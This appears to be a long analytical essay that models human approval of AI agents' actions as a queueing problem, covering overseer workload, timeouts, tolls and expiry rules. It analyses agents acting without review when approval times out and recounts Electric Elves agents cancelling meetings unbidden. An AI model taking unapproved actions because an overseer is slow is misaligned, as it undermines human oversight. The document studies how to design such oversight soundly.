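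Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, build such a simulation from records of people at work. A log records at regular intervals which vehicle the operator is attending to and what state each vehicle is in. From the log they extract samples of how vehicles change state with and without attention, how long the operator takes to switch vehicles, and which vehicle the operator chooses next.

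The simulation repeats a short cycle:

1. It draws a switching time from the samples, and all the vehicles carry on unattended until that time is up.
2. It draws the operator's choice of the next vehicle.
3. It draws an interaction with that vehicle and plays it through, while the others carry on.
4. It draws a new stretch of unattended behavior for the vehicle that has just received attention, and returns to the first step.

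The draws favor samples from similar situations. A sample of a vehicle's behavior must begin in the simulated vehicle's current state, and it gets more weight if it comes from about the same point in the mission. The draws for switching time and choice of vehicle depend on the state of the whole team. The simulated operator therefore picks vehicles much as real operators did in comparable moments, rather than in order of arrival or by an ideal rule.

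Switching time includes both working out which vehicle to help and just watching, because the two look the same in a log. It is easy to overlook, but it can reduce the number of agents at work. If the overseer in the example needed one minute to switch before each two-minute review, they could answer only one request every three minutes. On average, at most six agents could then be at work, compared with nine if switching took no time.

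Crandall and colleagues tried the method on a simulated search and rescue mission. They report that the model described the observed teams accurately and could predict how changes to the interface or the vehicles' autonomy would affect performance. A company that logs its coding sessions could use the same approach to estimate the benefit of a quicker review screen before building one. The method assumes that the vehicles are independent and that the operator deals with them individually, so it doesn't apply to swarms that follow group commands, but it suits approval requests fairly well.

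### Overseers who slow down as they get busier

A simulation can still mislead if it assumes that operators notice problems equally fast however busy they are. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this with 74 participants who supervised a mixed team of simulated vehicles. The larger the share of time an operator was busy, the longer vehicles waited because the operator's attention was elsewhere. When Donmez and colleagues built this relation into their simulation, it reproduced the data more accurately and made better predictions for teams with a different composition. The study had six times as many participants as the earlier experiment, so it is firmer evidence that the calculation should include inattention.

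An inattentive overseer can also look less busy than an attentive one. Suppose the overseer of ten agents takes an average of five minutes to notice each request, and the request joins the queue only then. The mean reply time rises from 6.0 to 9.8 minutes, and the average number of agents at work falls from 7.5 to 6.5. The overseer is busy 72% of the time, down from 83%, because the agents spend longer waiting and so send fewer requests. A manager who looked only at the overseer's workload might conclude that there was room for another agent or two. Adding them would make the overseer busier and, on Donmez and colleagues' evidence, slower to notice requests.

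Savla and Frazzoli (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, apply a similar idea to the work itself. In their queue, the time a task takes depends on how busy the operator has recently been. A number x between 0 and 1 keeps track of this. It moves towards 1 while the operator works and towards 0 while the operator rests, at the rate

dx/dt = (b − x) / τ,

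where b is 1 during work and 0 during rest, and τ determines how quickly the effect of past work fades. If τ is 30 minutes, a rested operator who works without a break reaches 0.63 after half an hour and 0.86 after an hour. The time per task is a U-shaped function of x, in line with an old finding in psychology, the Yerkes–Dodson law, that people perform best when they are neither bored nor under great pressure.

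Their rule releases the next task only when x has fallen below a threshold, even if other tasks are waiting. This can shorten the queue even though it makes the operator pause, as an invented example shows. Suppose a review takes two minutes when x is at most 0.7, and that above this level it lengthens steadily, reaching four minutes at x = 1. Requests arrive from many agents at a rate of 18 an hour. Normally the overseer is busy for 36 minutes in the hour and keeps up easily.

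Then a burst of requests keeps the overseer working without a break for so long that x approaches 1. Reviews take nearly four minutes, so the overseer answers only about 15 requests an hour. Since 18 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by three an hour, and the overseer never gets the rest that would bring reviews back to two minutes. If the software instead keeps x at about 0.7 by leaving about 50 seconds between reviews, the overseer answers 21 requests an hour and the backlog shrinks by three an hour.

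A closed loop of agents can't build up an endless backlog, but it can get stuck at the slower pace. If fifteen agents each work for 18 minutes at a time and each review takes four minutes, the mean reply time would be 42 minutes, with between four and five agents at work. With the pauses, the mean reply time would be about 25 minutes, with just over six agents at work.

Savla and Frazzoli prove that when tasks arrive at regular intervals and all involve the same amount of work, a suitable threshold achieves the highest rate of work that any release rule can sustain. They also find that the maximum rate is higher when the amount of work varies randomly between tasks. Their evidence from human operators is preliminary. Whether the result applies to approval requests depends largely on whether overloaded people slow down at all. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers respond to congestion by spending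 less effort on each draft, and if overseers do the same, enforced pauses would reduce the number of answers. The pauses might still be worthwhile if they improved the answers, but the theorem doesn't support that argument.

### Keeping some attention in reserve

If delay matters more than workload, an overseer's spare time isn't necessarily wasted. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, seven agents keep the overseer busy 64% of the time and eight keep them busy 71%, so a manager who accepted that limit would stop at seven.

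Whetten, Goodrich and Guo of Brigham Young University, where fan-out originated, also came to doubt that designers should maximize the number of robots per person. In the experiment they report in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, 48 people searched simulated buildings for bombs, 16 alone and the rest in pairs. Some had six bomb-sniffing robots, and others had a harder task with eight minesweepers as well. In the simpler task, people working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots going, while those in pairs kept 2.19 each. In the harder task, members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a "commander" in a chat window than people working alone and reported 27% less time pressure, which Whetten and colleagues took as a sign of spare capacity.

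The pairs gained little from it, however. In the harder task, a pair found 30.5 mines on average and a person alone found 28. Whetten and colleagues explain that most mines lay near the entrances to buildings, so the remaining ones were harder to find and mattered less. The simpler task had only five buildings to search, and extra robots added little.

They then used a computer simulation to test the effect of spare capacity without these constraints. The results suggested that teams whose operators have spare capacity can outperform teams that work at or near their maximum. The simulated operators were idealized. They never got distracted and attended to each robot exactly when its performance reached the lower threshold. They also shared a set of robots, so one could step in when another was busy. Some slack is more valuable for a single overseer, because nobody else can absorb a burst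 of requests, but the study didn't test this case.

### Anthropic's staff and their waiting agents

In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August 2026, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for human input, according to *Fortune*'s report on the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share of sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as planning for other agents and monitoring them, rose from 10% to 22%.

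A Korean-language summary by Park, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), describes how Wilmers and colleagues measured agent hours, employee hours and meta-work. Agent hours come from records of sessions that employees started themselves. They include the time the model spends computing and using tools, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are the number of employees times 40 hours a week. For meta-work, an automatic classifier sorted 2,000 one-line chat summaries by whether they were about managing agents or about the task itself.

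These definitions make the six-to-one ratio less dramatic than it sounds. A session can start subagents to work on parts of its task, and the study adds up their hours. One session with five subagents can therefore contribute several agent hours in an hour while only one session asks the employee for anything. Meta-work makes up 22% of sessions, which doesn't mean that employees spend 22% of their week managing agents. Some meta-work also reduces interruptions. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the study, mentions an agent that sorts other agents' requests.

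The coding sessions in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* were also idle for about 80% of the time. The figure fits the view that people are the limiting factor, but it doesn't show that requests were queueing. A single agent with no queue is idle for 80% of the time if it works for 45 seconds, a typical turn for Claude Code in early 2026, and then waits three minutes while its user reads the result and types an answer. In the example with 18-minute stretches of work, queueing would produce 80% idle time only if one overseer had about 45 agents.

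Nights could also explain much of the 80%. If a session works for five of the ten hours its owner is at the desk, it waits for half of the working day. If the owner leaves it open overnight and the measurement covers all 24 hours, it waits 79% of the time. Anthropic's rule against counting waits of more than 30 minutes would exclude the night, but Park gives that rule for agent hours, not for the 80%. Elapsed session time is therefore a poor measure of how long an agent waits for someone who is available.

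Agents also wait when no person is involved. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (2026), the developer Blahunka timed an overnight run in which one Claude Code session managed other agents, approving their plans and merging their work. The agents built eleven features one after another in 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. Anthropic's definition of agent hours would count tests and other tool use as work, so the 26% doesn't contradict the 80%. It does suggest that a faster overseer would not keep every agent's model busy. After Blahunka made a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features.

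Output at Anthropic also grew during this waiting. Park reports that code changes per engineer in 2026 reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. If attention was the limit throughout, each answer engineers gave must have led to more output, perhaps because the agents could do more before the next question. The engineers certainly weren't reading everything. Hochstein notes the study's estimate that an employee in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read one week's output from their agents, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

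Hochstein's main objection is that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A drone that circles over a target uses fuel and may be shot down. A coding agent that waits for an answer uses very few resources, and its user may be glad to have it ready when needed. If agents are cheap and the overseer's time is scarce, it can make sense to run more agents than the overseer can keep busy. In the example, an average of nine of the twenty agents are working and eleven are idle, but the overseer always has something to review.

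How much harm a delay does depends on the request. Hochstein quotes an engineer from the study who compares agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. The overseer can't tell from such requests which one to handle first, so an urgent one may wait behind several that could have been left until the afternoon.

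## The view that timeouts relieve the queue

An urgent request does less harm at the back of a queue if its agent can stop waiting and do something else. On a hopeful view, timeouts also protect the overseer, because each agent that gives up shortens the wait for those behind it. Agents give up most often when the queue is longest, so the queue would correct itself even if nobody chose the right team size in advance. Support for this view comes from research on office assistants that plan how long to wait for a person, and from mathematical models of telephone callers who hang up.

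### Assistants that plan how long to wait

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studies agents that need a decision from somebody who may not answer. Such an agent follows a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan that lists whom it asks, how long it waits for each and what it does next. Under the strategy H(5)A, the agent asks a human, waits up to five minutes for an answer and decides by itself if none comes. A plan can also include steps that give the human longer to reply, such as postponing a meeting.

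The agent finds the best plan by weighing the likely quality of each party's decision, the probability of a reply at each moment, the growing harm from delay and the harm done by buying time. In one example, an agent has to tell a small meeting whether its user will attend. The user is in the office and takes five minutes to reply on average. In the model's units, deciding at once is worth 14.8 and asking with a timeout is worth 41.9. Asking and waiting indefinitely is worth −277, because the harm from keeping the others in the meeting room grows exponentially and a few very long silences outweigh all the quick replies. Buying time as well as setting a timeout raises the value only from 41.9 to 42.05. For a large meeting in which the user would have only a passive part, asking with a timeout is worth 14.6, the same as deciding at once.

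The best timeout follows from comparing one more minute of waiting with what it might bring. The agent should keep waiting as long as

chance of a reply in the next minute × gain from the reply > cost of the next minute's delay.

In the off-switch example, the human's answer was worth 6 more than acting at once. If replies take five minutes on average and are equally likely to come at any moment, the expected gain from waiting another minute is about 6/5 = 1.2. Suppose the loss from delay grows with time, reaching t/10 per minute after t minutes. The agent should then give up after 12 minutes. It should give up after six minutes if replies take ten minutes on average, and after three if they take twenty.

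If each minute of delay does the same harm, however, the comparison has the same result at every moment, so an agent that was right to ask should never stop waiting. Scerri and colleagues also derive this result. A finite timeout makes sense only if something changes during the wait, for example if the harm per minute rises or a reply becomes less likely.

They tried their ideas in Electric Elves, a system that served their own research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent that rescheduled meetings, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. An early version learned from examples when to ask the user for a decision. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The developers added a fixed five-minute timeout, after which the agent acted. Performance improved, but one agent cancelled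 the group's weekly research meeting when its timeout expired, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The next version calculated a plan for each situation, based on where the user was and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that the serious errors never recurred, and that in most of the remaining errors the agent asked a few minutes too early. The developers were judging a system they used themselves, without a comparison group. Still, the contrast between the versions is good evidence that a timeout works well only if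 the action that follows it is sensible.

Electric Elves is weaker evidence about a shared queue because each agent had its own user. The agent's plan took into account the probability of a reply, based on an average reply time of five minutes at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. Questions from other agents did not affect that probability. When Scerri and colleagues raised the expected reply time in their calculations, the agent asked in fewer situations and eventually in none. Agents that shared an overseer would therefore ask less during a rush if they kept updating their estimates, but agents that planned using last month's reply times would not adjust.

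### Callers who hang up

In a queueing model that goes back to Palm, who studied telephone traffic, callers share a queue and each hangs up if the wait reaches the limit of their patience. These limits follow an exponential distribution. *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers* (Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman, 2002) points out that this queue reaches a steady state at any load, even above 1, when calls arrive faster than they can be handled.

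Timeouts limit the queue because a longer queue loses requests faster. Suppose 36 requests an hour reach an overseer who can review 30, a load of 1.2, and agents would wait an average of ten minutes before giving up. Requests arrive at a rate of 0.6 per minute. A busy overseer completes 0.5 per minute, and timeouts add 0.1 per minute to the departure rate for each waiting request. With one request waiting, arrivals and departures balance. With five waiting, requests depart at a rate of 1.0 per minute and the queue soon shrinks.

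Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005), in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*, give the exact solution. For one overseer, with arrival rate λ, service rate μ and leaving rate θ (one divided by the average patience), the share of time in which the overseer is idle is

p₀ = 1 / [1 + λ/μ + λ²/(μ(μ + θ)) + λ³/(μ(μ + θ)(μ + 2θ)) + …].

Each new term has a larger factor in its denominator, so the sum is finite at any load. In the example p₀ is 0.158, so the overseer is busy 84% of the time and reviews 25.3 requests an hour, or 70% of those that arrive. The other 30% leave. The average wait, including the agents that gave up, is the share that leave divided by θ, or 3.0 minutes.

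| Patience | Requests reviewed | Mean waiting time (min) | Overseer idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average 2 min | 58% | 0.8 | 30% |
| Random, average 10 min | 70% | 3.0 | 16% |
| Random, average 30 min | 77% | 6.9 | 8% |
| Random, average 60 min | 80% | 12.0 | 4% |
| Exactly 10 min for every agent | 78% | 6.4 | 7% |

At this load, the overseer can review at most 30 of every 36 requests, so at least a sixth must go unreviewed under any rule. More go unreviewed when agents give up waiting, because the queue sometimes runs empty and leaves the overseer idle, even though an agent may have left a few minutes earlier. A fixed timeout, which programmers would normally set, loses fewer requests than random timeouts with the same average, because no agent gives up in the first minutes. But it also makes the average wait twice as long.

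Agents that leave the queue shorten the wait for the others by more than an equal drop in arrivals would. Garnett and colleagues calculate the effect for a call center with 50 staff, 48 one-minute calls arriving per minute, and callers willing to wait two minutes on average. About 3% of callers hang up, and the average wait is 3.6 seconds, compared with 20.8 seconds if nobody hung up. If nobody hung up but 3% fewer people called, the average wait would be about 9 seconds. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn explain that callers who hang up reduce the work when the center is most congested.

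However, results from call centers understate how many requests would go unanswered with a single overseer. In one of Mandelbaum and Zeltyn's examples, calls arrive exactly as fast as 400 staff can handle them, and callers are willing to wait, on average, as long as a call takes. Only 2% hang up. With one overseer and the same load and relative patience, 37% of requests would go unanswered. When there are 400 staff, someone finishes a call every fraction of a second, so even an impatient caller is likely to get through. But a request behind a single overseer's long review is likely to time out before the review ends.

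### Why an agent has more reason to stay when others leave

Palm's model takes patience as given. But a sensible designer would consider the expected wait when setting a timeout, and that wait depends on everyone else's timeouts. Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, ask whether such choices can reach an equilibrium. Their callers can't see the queue but know from experience how long waits tend to be. Each caller weighs the benefit of an answer against the burden of waiting, which grows by the same amount every minute, and chooses the patience that is best for them.

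The paper proves that there is exactly one equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which nobody would gain by changing their own patience. In the basic queue, waits lengthen as more callers stay, which makes staying less attractive, so only one level of staying can persist.

In the off-switch example, asking is worthwhile only if a reply takes less than twelve minutes on average. The review takes two minutes, so an agent should join the queue only if its average wait would be less than ten. Suppose that half of the agents that find the overloaded overseer busy stay until they get an answer, and the rest leave at once. Those that stay wait five minutes on average, so the others would do better to stay too. If four out of five stay, the average wait is 50 minutes and joining is a mistake. If two thirds stay, the average wait is exactly ten minutes, and agents do equally well by staying or leaving.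 The overseer then reviews 71% of all requests, nearly the same share as when agents have random patience averaging ten minutes.

This guards against runaway queues, but it helps the agents less than it seems to. At the balance point, an agent that joins the queue loses as much by waiting as it gains from the answer, so only agents that find the overseer free benefit from asking. This doesn't settle whether all the agents could gain by joining less often.

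When agents differ, the overseer's time in equilibrium also tends to go to the requests for which an answer matters more, without anyone having to rank them. This is because, as Mandelbaum and Shimkin prove, a caller who gains more from an answer, relative to what they lose by waiting, never gives up sooner than one who gains less. This works only as well as agents can judge their own risks. An agent that is wrongly confident in its action expects to gain little from an answer and leaves the queue early.

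In the basic model, everyone either leaves immediately or stays to the end. The chance of reaching the overseer in the next minute doesn't fall during the wait, so an agent that was right to wait for one minute is right to wait for another. When each minute of waiting did the same harm, the agents of Scerri and colleagues never gave up, for the same reason. Mandelbaum and Shimkin get timeouts between these extremes by adding a small chance that a caller will never get an answer and won't be told. The idea had a precedent in Palm's data from telephone exchanges around Stockholm, where callers who had misdialed often heard no ringing tone and could have waited forever.

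The equivalent for an approval request is an overseer who has gone home or overlooked the request. Suppose this happens to one request in ten, and that the others wait an average of ten minutes, exponentially distributed. After 22 minutes of silence, the agent's request is as likely to be lost as to be still in line, and the chance of an answer in the next minute has fallen by almost half since the agent began to wait. At some point that chance is too small to justify another minute's delay. Cummings and Mitchell's drones waited mostly because operators hadn't noticed their problems, so a timeout would be valuable there even without a queue. Mandelbaum and Shimkin also find that when service is faster, more callers are willing to wait at all, but those who do often give up sooner. For an agent, too, a long silence is a stronger sign of trouble when the overseer is normally quick.

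*Adaptive Behavior of Impatient Customers in Tele-Queues* (Zohar, Mandelbaum and Shimkin, 2002) presents empirical evidence that telephone callers adapt their patience to the waits they expect. *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* (Shimkin and Mandelbaum, 2004) extends the theory to nonlinear waiting costs, which would suit an agent with a deadline. But a software agent's timeout is usually a setting that stays the same when the queue is busy, unless somebody has written code to change it. The equilibrium also depends on correct expectations, which an agent that has just started can't have from its own experience. Neither Garnett and colleagues nor Mandelbaum and Shimkin allow callers to ring back, so their results don't cover agents that repeat a request.

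### Actions that nobody reviewed

The queue in the overload example stays short because almost 11 requests an hour time out unanswered. In a closed loop, more can time out, because agents that stop waiting soon have new questions. If the twenty agents in the earlier table have timeouts that average ten minutes and continue their tasks when these expire, their average wait falls from 20 minutes to 4.3, and 15 of them are working instead of nine.

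This is the best argument for timeouts, since the agents do 70% more work and the overseer still reviews 29 requests an hour, down from 30. But the agents now send 51 requests an hour, so 22 go unreviewed where none did before. Because the queue is short, a manager who measures only its length would conclude that the overload was gone.

The loss from those 22 requests depends on the expiry rule. Some harmful actions go ahead if the agent acts without approval, while useful work is lost if it drops the action. In the off-switch example, the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10. The table shows the average value of each outcome, before subtracting anything for delay, as the harm done in the other 20% of cases varies. The last column shows the average reply time at which delay cancels the reply's advantage over the better expiry rule, if each minute subtracts half a unit.

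| If the action turns out badly | Overseer answers | Agent acts at expiry | Agent drops the action | Longest reply worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing it costs 5 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 min |
| It does damage worth 30 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 12 min |
| It does permanent damage worth 100 | 8 | −12 | 0 | 16 min |

When an action is easy to undo, acting at expiry is nearly as good as getting an answer, so the agent loses very little by leaving the queue early. An agent whose action may do permanent damage should wait longer, and if no answer comes, dropping the action is much better than taking it. In this example, acting and dropping do equally well when the damage is worth 40. A single timeout and expiry rule for every action will therefore be wrong for many of them. Agents with reversible actions that leave after a minute or two also make room for those with more reason to wait.

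At 120% load, when requests expire after a random wait averaging ten minutes, the overseer's 25 reviews an hour are worth about 202 units. If the agents act on the expired requests without review, those actions add 75 units an hour in the first row of the table and 21 in the second. In the third row they subtract 129, nearly two thirds of the reviews' value. In every row, about two of the unreviewed actions an hour are harmful. If the agents drop all the expired requests instead, they avoid this harm but lose eight to nine useful actions an hour.

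In SARC, Besanson requires every rule that sends an action to a person to set a time limit for the decision, and the system denies the action if nobody has decided by then. Besanson calls a request without such a limit "deferred autonomy". Rules can differ by class of action, so a customer-service agent can answer routine queries freely but still need a person's approval for credit decisions.

Refusing by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A drone that is refused a change of route keeps flying towards the danger, and a programmer's agent that is refused an urgent security fix leaves the flaw open. In such cases, doing nothing may cause the irreversible harm. The designer has to compare the damage from a wrong action with the damage from a missed one, and labelling the action "irreversible" addresses only the first.

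An agent can sometimes avoid both rules. Scerri and colleagues' agents could postpone a meeting, which is easier to put right than cancelling it, although the meeting that was moved almost 50 times shows that small delays add up. Their improved version preferred one long postponement to a series of short ones. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for large groups of agents, keeps a question open after its time limit expires and passes it to the responsible agent's superior, along with the evidence gathered so far. The superior can ask for clarification, give the work to another agent or remove the need for the answer. The system doesn't treat a missing result as an accepted one. This relieves the original respondent, but if every superior eventually turns to the same person, the request still ends up in that person's queue, only later.

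Leaving the queue does the least harm when an agent has found the answer elsewhere, because nothing goes unreviewed and no work is lost. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack a piece of information, such as a delivery deadline for a purchase. An agent can ask the person they all share, keep searching old records while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In this model, the option to withdraw never raises an agent's total cost when it is the only one asking.

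Letting an agent withdraw its question doesn't always reduce demand on the person. An agent that can't search after asking may search first and ask only if that fails, but one that can withdraw has less to lose by asking immediately. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent's search has a 50% chance of success and the person is available half the time. Withdrawal lowers the agent's expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. When they allowed repeated searches and varied the settings, withdrawal increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of cases. The extra questions were still worthwhile for the agent that asked them, but the calculation left out other agents waiting for the same person.

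## The view that agents deciding separately overload the overseer

On this view, agents that decide separately whether to ask will overload the overseer even if each decision is sensible, because each agent weighs the value of an answer against its own wait and ignores the extra waiting it causes others. If the overseer spends two minutes on one request, every request behind it waits two minutes longer, and many that arrive before the queue next empties wait longer too. The sum of these extra waits is the imposed delay.

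The argument comes from the economics of traffic. A driver picks the fastest route without considering the delay that one more car causes everyone else. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) applied this argument to queues and showed that a toll can correct the error.

### What one more request costs

Suppose that a review takes two minutes on average and that an answer is worth 40 minutes of waiting to an agent. The permanently damaging action in the earlier table fits if each minute of delay subtracts a fifth of a unit, because the answer was worth 8 units more than dropping the action. Agents can't see the queue, but they know the average wait for a reply. They have more possible questions than the overseer can answer. An agent that doesn't ask drops the action and gains nothing.

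In the simplest open queue, the mean reply time in minutes is 60 / (30 − requests per hour). An answer is worth a 40-minute wait, so agents benefit from asking as long as replies take less time than that. They therefore send more requests until the mean reply time reaches 40 minutes, at 28.5 requests an hour. The overseer is then busy 95% of the time, but the wait cancels out the value of the answers, so the agents would be no worse off without an overseer.

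*Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* (Hilderbrand and Edelson, 1975) studied tolls for queues that customers can decline to join. Hassin and Haviv's textbook, *To Queue or Not to Queue*, gives the solution for a hidden queue like this one. The agents' total gain is the number of requests times the gain per request, which is 40 minutes minus the reply time.

| Requests per hour | Mean reply time (min) | Delay imposed by one more request (min) | Total gain per hour (min) |
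|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 4 | 540 |
| 20 | 6 | 12 | 680 |
| 23.3 | 8.9 | 31 | 723 |
| 25 | 12 | 60 | 700 |
| 27 | 20 | 180 | 540 |
| 28.5 | 40 | 760 | 0 |

The total gain is highest at 23.3 requests an hour, when replies take about nine minutes. Adding another five requests an hour eliminates that gain. At 28.5 an hour, one more request adds 760 minutes to the combined wait of the others, because the queue so rarely empties that hundreds of later requests each wait a little longer.

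The best rate follows from adding the imposed delay to the agent's own reply time. With the arrival rate λ and the service rate μ both in requests per minute,

own reply time = 1 / (μ − λ),

imposed delay = λ / (μ − λ)².

Their sum is μ / (μ − λ)². One more request is worth sending as long as this sum is below 40 minutes. With μ at 0.5, the sum reaches 40 minutes when μ − λ is √(0.5/40), or 0.112 per minute. The overseer then has spare capacity for 6.7 requests an hour, and the best rate is 23.3 requests an hour. At that rate, an agent's own reply time is 8.9 minutes and the delay it imposes is 31.1 minutes.

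The gap closes if each agent subtracts the delay its request imposes on others, 31.1 minutes, from the value of an answer before deciding whether to ask. Agents then ask only while replies take less than 8.9 minutes, and requests settle at 23.3 an hour. Human customers would have to be charged money for the delay, but software agents can include it in their calculation. Nobody pays anything, so the agents keep the whole gain of 723 minutes an hour.

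The charge matters more when review times vary. In the earlier example, where nine reviews take one minute each and the tenth takes eleven, agents deciding separately send 27.6 requests an hour, while the best rate is 21.6. Hassin and Haviv report the general result that the proportional gap between the two rates widens as review times become more variable.

In a closed loop, asking never becomes worthless, because waiting agents send no new requests, but the same fault appears in a milder form. The twenty agents in the earlier table work for 18 minutes between questions and wait 22 minutes for each reply. Since an answer is worth 40 minutes, each agent does best by asking every time, and together they gain about 540 minutes an hour. If every agent skipped half of its questions at random and dropped the actions it would have asked about, replies would take 8.9 minutes and the total gain would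 rise to about 830 minutes an hour.

### Agents that can see the queue

In Naor's model, customers see how many others are waiting before they decide whether to join. An agent willing to wait up to 40 minutes for an answer would take the twentieth place in the queue, where it expects a reply in 40 minutes, but not the twenty-first. This limit stays the same however fast others arrive, which Naor considered enough to cast serious doubt on whether it was best for everyone. The place an agent takes matters more when more agents will arrive after it, because they may have to wait longer.

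By Naor's formula, the best limit for the group is ten requests, including the one under review, if 15 arrive per hour. The limit falls to five if 36 arrive, as in the earlier overload example, and to three if 60 arrive. At 36 an hour, agents that each follow their own interest get 29.9 reviews an hour and wait 31 minutes for each, for a total gain of about 270 minutes. With a limit of five, the overseer reviews only 27 requests an hour but replies in 6.7 minutes, and the total gain rises to about 900 minutes.

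A designer can enforce the limit directly or set a charge of between 28 and 30 minutes, which makes the fifth place worth taking but not the sixth. Naor warned that a plain limit would have to be explained very carefully, because turning away customers who are willing to queue seems to defy common sense. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* (Yechiali, 1971) extends the result from random arrivals to other arrival patterns. It finds that, in general, customers acting in their own interest still don't produce the best outcome for the group, and tolls can still correct this.

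Whoever sets the charge should not also profit from it. Naor's analysis suggests that an outside firm that supplied the overseer and kept the revenue would set the charge too high in a visible queue. Hilderbrand and Edelson found that the most profitable charge is also the best one if all customers value their time equally and the firm can use a simple two-part tariff. If customers value their time differently, the most profitable charge can be higher than the best one, lower or the same.

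### Timeouts that are too long for the group

Agents make the same error when deciding whether to stop waiting. In a first-come queue, an agent's place only improves, so one that was right to join has no reason to leave, even though leaving would move everyone behind it up. Hassin (1985), in *On the Optimality of First Come Last Served Queues*, found a rule that corrects this without any charge. As Hassin and Haviv explain it, the newest request interrupts the review in progress, and older requests move back. The agent in last place delays nobody, because everyone else, including all future arrivals, goes ahead of it. The best moment for it to leave is therefore also the best moment for the group. With 36 requests an hour, it would leave when pushed into sixth place, which keeps the queue at Naor's limit of five.

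The comparison shows that people wait too long in a first-come queue, but last-come service would be hard on a human overseer, who would have to drop each review when a new request arrived and later recall where it stood. An agent could also withdraw its request and resend it to get to the front. Hassin and Haviv suggest putting each new request second to last instead. The last agent then stays last, the overseer is interrupted less often, and agents gain less from resending requests. Platz and Østerdal (2017) reach a similar conclusion about a different problem, in which people choose when to join the queue after the server opens. They find that among all rules that keep the server busy while anyone is waiting, first-come service gives the lowest welfare and last-come service the highest.

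Most designers will keep the first-come queue and set a timeout. The next table shows what happens if the overseer receives 36 requests an hour and every agent has the same timeout. An answer is still worth 40 minutes of an agent's time, and an agent that times out drops the action.

| Timeout (min) | Reviews per hour | Mean waiting time (min) | Total gain per hour (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.1 | 1.1 | 799 |
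| 6 | 26.3 | 3.6 | 869 |
| 10 | 27.9 | 6.4 | 833 |
| 20 | 29.4 | 14.1 | 608 |
| 30 | 29.8 | 22.9 | 308 |
| 40 | 29.9 | 32.2 | −23 |

If an answer is worth 40 minutes to an agent and all agents use the same timeout, the best timeout is about six minutes. A designer thinking of only one agent might let it wait up to 40 minutes, but if every designer did so, the agents together would be slightly worse off than if none had ever asked.

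However, agents that choose separately won't keep to six minutes. If all the others do, an agent still waiting after six minutes is next in line, because every request ahead of it has either reached the overseer or timed out. On average, the current review will take two more minutes and the agent's own review another two. An answer is worth 40 minutes of waiting to the agent, so it does better to stay for the extra four. The group gains very little, since the overseer would have been busy with another agent's request anyway. On average, between three and four agents have joined the queue behind it by then, and one of them may now time out instead. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so all the timeouts grow.

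### Agents that expect too little from an answer

The argument so far depends on agents knowing what an answer is worth. An agent that is overconfident about its action asks too rarely and leaves the queue too early. This counteracts the overload caused by agents deciding separately, and which effect is larger varies from case to case.

In the hidden queue, the best reply time was 8.9 minutes. If all agents believe an answer is worth only 8.9 minutes when it is really worth 40, they stop sending requests once replies take 8.9 minutes. Requests then settle at 23.3 an hour, the best rate, because the two errors cancel exactly. Agents that value an answer at 20 minutes still send too many requests, 27 an hour, while those that value it at four minutes send too few, 15 an hour. The total gain is 540 minutes in each of these last two cases.

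The dividing line between asking too often and asking too seldom is an estimated worth equal to the square root of the product of the answer's true worth and the review time, here √(40 × 2), or about 9 minutes. This threshold rises more slowly than the true worth. For an answer worth 400 minutes it is 28 minutes, so agents could value the answer at about a fourteenth of its true worth before they asked too seldom, provided there were enough questions to fill the queue.

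Even when the number of requests is right, the wrong agents may be sending them. If half the agents are overconfident and never ask, the overseer will spend the day reviewing the careful half's actions, and the actions that most need a review may go ahead without one. A charge for asking can't fix this and may make it worse. If a designer added the 31-minute charge that suits agents with accurate expectations, agents that value an answer at 20 minutes would stop asking altogether.

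### When to search, work or ask

Agents often have more choices than asking or giving up. One that isn't sure whether an action is permitted may find a standing instruction in old messages or have other work to do in the meantime. The model of agents with missing information by Wang and colleagues, discussed earlier in connection with withdrawn questions, includes both possibilities.

In each period of their model, an agent can make one search, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. The agents share one person, who is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question per period. A task is complete when its work is done and the information has arrived, either from a search or from the person. The model adds a penalty for each period a task is unfinished, which is higher for urgent tasks, and separate penalties for searching, for notifying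 the person and for the person's answer. The aim is to minimize the total penalty across all tasks.

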